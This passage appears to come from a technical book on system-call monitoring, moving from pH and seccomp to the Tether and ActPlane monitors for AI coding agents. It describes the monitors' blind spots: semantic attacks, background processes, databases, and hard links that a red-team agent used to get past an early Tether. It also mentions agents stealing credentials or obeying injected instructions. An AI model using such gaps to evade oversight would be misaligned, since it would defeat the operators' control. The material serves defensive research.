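One way to soften the response is to make it proportional to the evidence. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) describes pH, a modified Linux kernel that did this. The name stands for "process homeostasis", after the way a body keeps its internal conditions stable. pH kept a profile of lookahead pairs for every program, and treated a call as an anomaly if the profile lacked any of the pairs that the call formed with the five calls before it.

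pH counted the anomalies among a process's last 128 calls. If the count *n* was above zero, it delayed the next call by

delay = 2<sup>*n*</sup> × *c*,

where *c* is a factor that the operator sets. In the tests *c* was 4, and the unit was the kernel's clock tick of a hundredth of a second:

| Anomalies in the last 128 calls | Delay per call |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | 0.08 seconds |
| 2 | 0.16 seconds |
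| 4 | 0.64 seconds |
| 10 | 41 seconds |
| 20 | 11.7 hours |

Delaying system calls tolerates imperfect detection because it doesn't require a single point at which an attack is declared. A false alarm with one or two anomalies slows the program until those anomalies are more than 128 calls old. An attack that causes a burst of anomalies slows almost to a standstill. Network connections usually time out long before the delay ends, and an administrator has hours to investigate.

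Even small delays can add up, though, because they apply to every call while the count is above zero. A single anomaly adds about ten seconds in total (128 calls × 0.08 seconds). Because the windows overlap, one unfamiliar call can produce up to six anomalies, and each call then takes an extra 2.56 seconds.

Somayaji and Forrest also gave pH a harsher response. When a process starts another program with `execve`, pH switches to the new program's profile, which an attacker could use to escape the old one. pH can therefore refuse `execve` to any process that has had too many recent anomalies. The group tested both responses on three attacks that give an intruder root access:

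| Attack | Anomalies | Delays alone | Refusing `execve` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back door in the login program ssh | 5, over two processes | The intruder gets in, but the connection is very slow | The attack fails |
| Buffer overflow in ssh | 4 | The intruder gets a root shell with 0.64 seconds of delay per call | The attack fails |
| Kernel flaw, exploited through sendmail | 47 in one process | The attack stalls for at least two hours | No effect |

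The last attack makes sendmail leave a root shell on the disk for the attacker to start later. Refusing `execve` doesn't help, because sendmail doesn't need to start the shell itself.

Monitoring every process made compiling a Linux kernel about 4% slower. False alarms were a bigger problem. When Somayaji and Forrest ran pH on their own computers, the first programs it slowed down were desktop clocks and battery monitors. These make so many repetitive calls that pH soon marked their profiles as complete, so the new calls they made when the user moved a window set off false alarms. The same happened to the X server, which controls the display, and a delay there could freeze the user's whole session. Starting and stopping the X server a few times during training avoided most of this.

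Large programs such as the Netscape browser and the Emacs editor, however, varied so much in their behaviour that pH tended never to finish their profiles, and so it never delayed them. The same would probably happen with a coding agent and its shell. Delays also work partly by frustrating a human intruder, whereas an agent following injected instructions would wait. *ActPlane* puts the usual wait for each reply from an agent's model at 2 to 10 seconds, so a few short delays might not be noticeable.

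A later commercial product, Primary Response, blocked unusual calls that changed files. According to Forrest and colleagues, most applications handle failed file calls better than other failed calls.

### Lists of permitted calls

A monitor can also refuse any system call that isn't on a list of allowed ones. Systrace, which Niels Provos wrote in 2002, compared each call and its arguments with a written policy. A policy for a name server might let it accept requests on port 53 and write to the system log, while denying any other network activity.

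Systrace could draft such a policy from a training run by recording each call the program made and adding a line that permitted it. The user then edited lines that were too specific, for instance by replacing the random name of a temporary file with a pattern. If the program later made a call that the policy didn't cover, Systrace paused the program and asked the user whether to allow the call. Once the policy seemed complete, Systrace could deny such calls automatically and return an error to the program.

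Like a profile of normal behavior, a policy drafted this way has gaps. The questions to the user were meant to fill them, but the user must be able to tell whether an unfamiliar call is safe. In a 2015 presentation, OpenBSD's developers described Systrace as hard to use intelligently. They had failed to make it mandatory and counted one success, a sandbox for the part of OpenSSH that runs before a user logs in.

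A simpler method is seccomp, the Linux facility that limits a process to chosen system calls. Kerrisk (2023), in *System Programming for Linux Containers*, notes that most programs use only a small subset of Linux's system calls. A filter can block the rest without affecting the program, which removes possible ways to attack the kernel. A developer can find the necessary calls by recording which ones the program makes as it runs, or by analysing the code, as Canella's group did with their compiler.

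A seccomp filter receives the number of the call and its raw arguments, but can't follow an address to the memory it points to. An attacker therefore can't fool the filter by changing a file name after the check, because the filter never reads the name. For the same reason, the filter can't distinguish `/etc/shadow` from `index.html`. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and leaves rules about the flow of information to other mechanisms.

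For a general-purpose agent, the list of allowed calls has to include whatever its shell, Python, git, compilers and package managers need. In the earlier example, stealing the user's credentials used only calls that fixing the date test also needed, so a filter that allows the fix can't block the theft. The filter can still block calls that ordinary development never uses, such as those that load code into the kernel. That makes it harder for an agent to break out of its container, but doesn't prevent it from misusing the access it already has.

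Rules about particular files and commands can be stricter, but someone has to write them for each project and task. *ActPlane* examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents, and found 1,127 rules that a monitor could in principle check from an agent's effects on the system. Only 26.4% were specific enough to enforce as written. Another 64.2% depended on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current request.

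Some rules also concern the order of events. "Run the tests before committing" permits both actions, so a list that treats each call separately can't enforce it. The monitor has to record earlier actions.

### Tether: run first, decide afterwards

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) combines such a record with the ability to undo. The system takes five steps to handle each command that an agent proposes.

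1. It runs the command in a disposable file layer. The command can read the real files, but its changes go to a scratch directory.
2. It records the system calls with strace. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request before it leaves the machine.
3. It translates the calls into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy, delete and upload. If a process reads one file and then writes another, Tether infers a copy. If it reads a file and then sends data, Tether infers an upload.
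4. It updates sensitivity labels, which run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and checks the actions against a policy.
5. If the policy permits every action, Tether commits the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

The labels make the decision depend on earlier commands. Suppose `servers.csv`, a company's inventory, is Sensitive and `report.txt` is Public. The policy lets the agent upload only Public files to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The agent now runs three commands:

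| Command | System calls | Label of `report.txt` afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | `openat`, `read`, `connect`, `sendto` | Public | Allow |
| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | `openat`, `read`, `write` | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload `report.txt` | `openat`, `read`, `connect`, `sendto` | Sensitive | Refuse |

The two uploads run the same command and make the same system calls, so a monitor that checked each command separately would have to allow both or block both. Tether blocks the second because the report received the inventory's label during the copy.

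When a command copies one file *s* to a destination *d*, the rule is

new label of *d* = the higher of (label of *s*, label of *d*'s folder).

A file made by combining several others gets the highest of their labels. The label therefore stays with the data through any number of copies, and the policy needs only one rule about uploads. A monitor that used a log of past events instead of labels would need a separate pattern for each chain of copies. With *m* ways to copy a file and chains of up to *k* copies, that makes *m* + *m*<sup>2</sup> + … + *m*<sup>*k*</sup> patterns. For *m* = 3 and *k* = 4 there would be 120, and an attacker could still evade them all by making a fifth copy.

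The agent also has a label, which rises to Sensitive if a command prints a Sensitive file to the screen, because the file's contents then enter the agent's conversation. The higher label restricts what the agent may send later. Copying the file doesn't raise the agent's label, because the agent never receives the contents. This is more precise than Agent-Warden's single mark, which spreads from a process to everything it writes.

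Tether still can't observe how data moves inside a process. If a script reads file A and then writes file B, Tether treats B as containing data from A, even if the script wrote something unrelated. The data-flow models of the 2000s learned relations between arguments from normal runs. Tether instead uses this conservative rule, which causes some false alarms.

The proxy can't hold a request until the command has finished, because the command may need the reply to continue. It therefore checks the command's actions so far and then forwards or drops the request. If the command later does something forbidden, Tether can discard the file changes but can't take back a request it has already forwarded.

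The policy is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Sistla's group proved seven properties of the policy that hold for sequences of actions of any length. One is that Secret data never enter the agent's conversation if the agent starts without any. The proofs take the inferred actions as given, so they don't cover mistakes in step 3. To look for such mistakes, the group had another AI agent try to get past the monitor. The attacking agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, which had gaps such as overlooking hard links (second names for the same file). After two rounds of repairs, it no longer succeeded.

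### What Tether caught and what it left out

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. For comparison, they also tested Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model reviews proposed commands. These are the results for runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action:

| Monitor | Recall, MonitoringBenchHonest | False positives | Recall, LinuxArena | False positives |
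|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs and interfered with 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones. Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts because the command line doesn't show what a script will do. But Tether wasn't better in every respect on LinuxArena, where Auto Mode with Tether's policy had only a third as many false positives as Tether and missed just two of the 145 attacks.

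Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested changes to protected files such as `/etc/passwd`, which installing a package can cause. Another seven came from contact with outside addresses not mentioned in the task. Sistla's group thinks Tether was right to refuse these actions, but users may disagree if an installation fails as a result. The remaining 17 came from reading sensitive files, often through broad commands. For example, a search of the whole disk opens secret files even if the agent doesn't need them, and system calls can't show whether the agent used what it read.

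The false-positive rates would probably be somewhat higher on new tasks, because the group tested each draft of the policy, which a language model wrote, on benchmark runs and revised it until it stopped blocking too much harmless work. The group also set the labels and permitted addresses for each task from its description, as an operator would have to do. Even at the reported rates, most refusals in ordinary use would be mistaken. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, only about 2% of the runs that Tether interrupted would be attacks.

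The perfect recall also covers only part of each benchmark. Sistla and colleagues classify 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs as semantic, meaning a monitor would have to understand the content. For example, an agent that writes harmful code into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about where data can go. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases. Tether stops tracing when the main command ends, so it can't follow a process that keeps running. It also can't tell which records in a database are sensitive.

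It can at least block an agent from starting background processes or contacting databases, or ask the user first. That would close the gap, but development often requires both actions, and the group gives no false-positive rate for this stricter policy. The group also excluded runs that it couldn't replay or that used outside services it couldn't imitate.

Sistla's group reports that strace slowed its experiments significantly but gives no figure. At the 45 microseconds per call that Gregg measured in 2014, a command that makes 10,000 calls would take about half a second longer. Tether also needs time to set up the file layer and check the policy. Sistla's group suggests replacing strace with eBPF, which would make tracing faster and could also cover background processes.

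### ActPlane: stopping an action in the kernel

ActPlane already uses eBPF. It also attaches labels to processes, files and network addresses and passes them along, but it has no disposable layer. It makes its decision at each operation, and a rule can have one of three effects:

- *Block* refuses an operation before it happens.
- *Kill* ends the process just after the operation.
- *Notify* lets the process continue and sends the agent advice.

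Killing a process prevents harm only if the operation that triggers the kill comes before the harm, so killing a process after it has deleted a file is too late. One of the published rules kills git when an agent starts a commit, unless the tests have passed since the code last changed. Starting git does no damage, so the rule can still stop the commit.

ActPlane differs from Tether mainly in that it can prevent an operation but can't undo earlier ones. If a script changes ten files and then attempts something forbidden, the ten changes remain. But ActPlane does follow background processes that the agent starts, and its overhead is known. With 32 rules loaded, replaying an agent's work took 1.9% longer and compiling a Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%.

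ActPlane's developers had a language model translate 607 rules from the instruction files into ActPlane's rule language, at about three cents each. An agent can also add rules for itself while it works, but it can't weaken any rule loaded before it started. A prompt injection can therefore at worst remove the restrictions the agent placed on itself. AgentBouncer also uses a language model, but to judge each call without written rules.

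*ActPlane* reports a test on the 361 tasks of the OpenAgentSafety benchmark. A language model read each task's description and wrote a policy before the agent began. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped it in 78 of these (74%). It missed harmful text in messages and files, and changes made inside other services, such as a database. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it. That is more than three times Tether's false-positive rate, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because Tether's test left out the runs it couldn't interpret.

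A refusal doesn't have to end the agent's work, since the agent can read an explanation and try something else. A conventional sandbox returns only a short error code, so the agent may have to guess what went wrong. ActPlane's developers compared refusals with and without explanations in 190 recorded situations, 114 of which involved breaking a rule. ActPlane detected about three-quarters of the violations either way. When the refusal identified the broken rule and explained how to comply, the agent corrected itself in 97.7% of the detected cases, compared with 31.4% after a bare refusal.

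Explanations also made ActPlane more likely to wrongly hold back an agent that was following the rules. This happened in 18 of 76 such situations with explanations and in one without. Nearly all of the 18 came from rules that were too broad. Perhaps an agent accepts a reason even when it is wrong, but looks for another way to do the job when it receives only an error.
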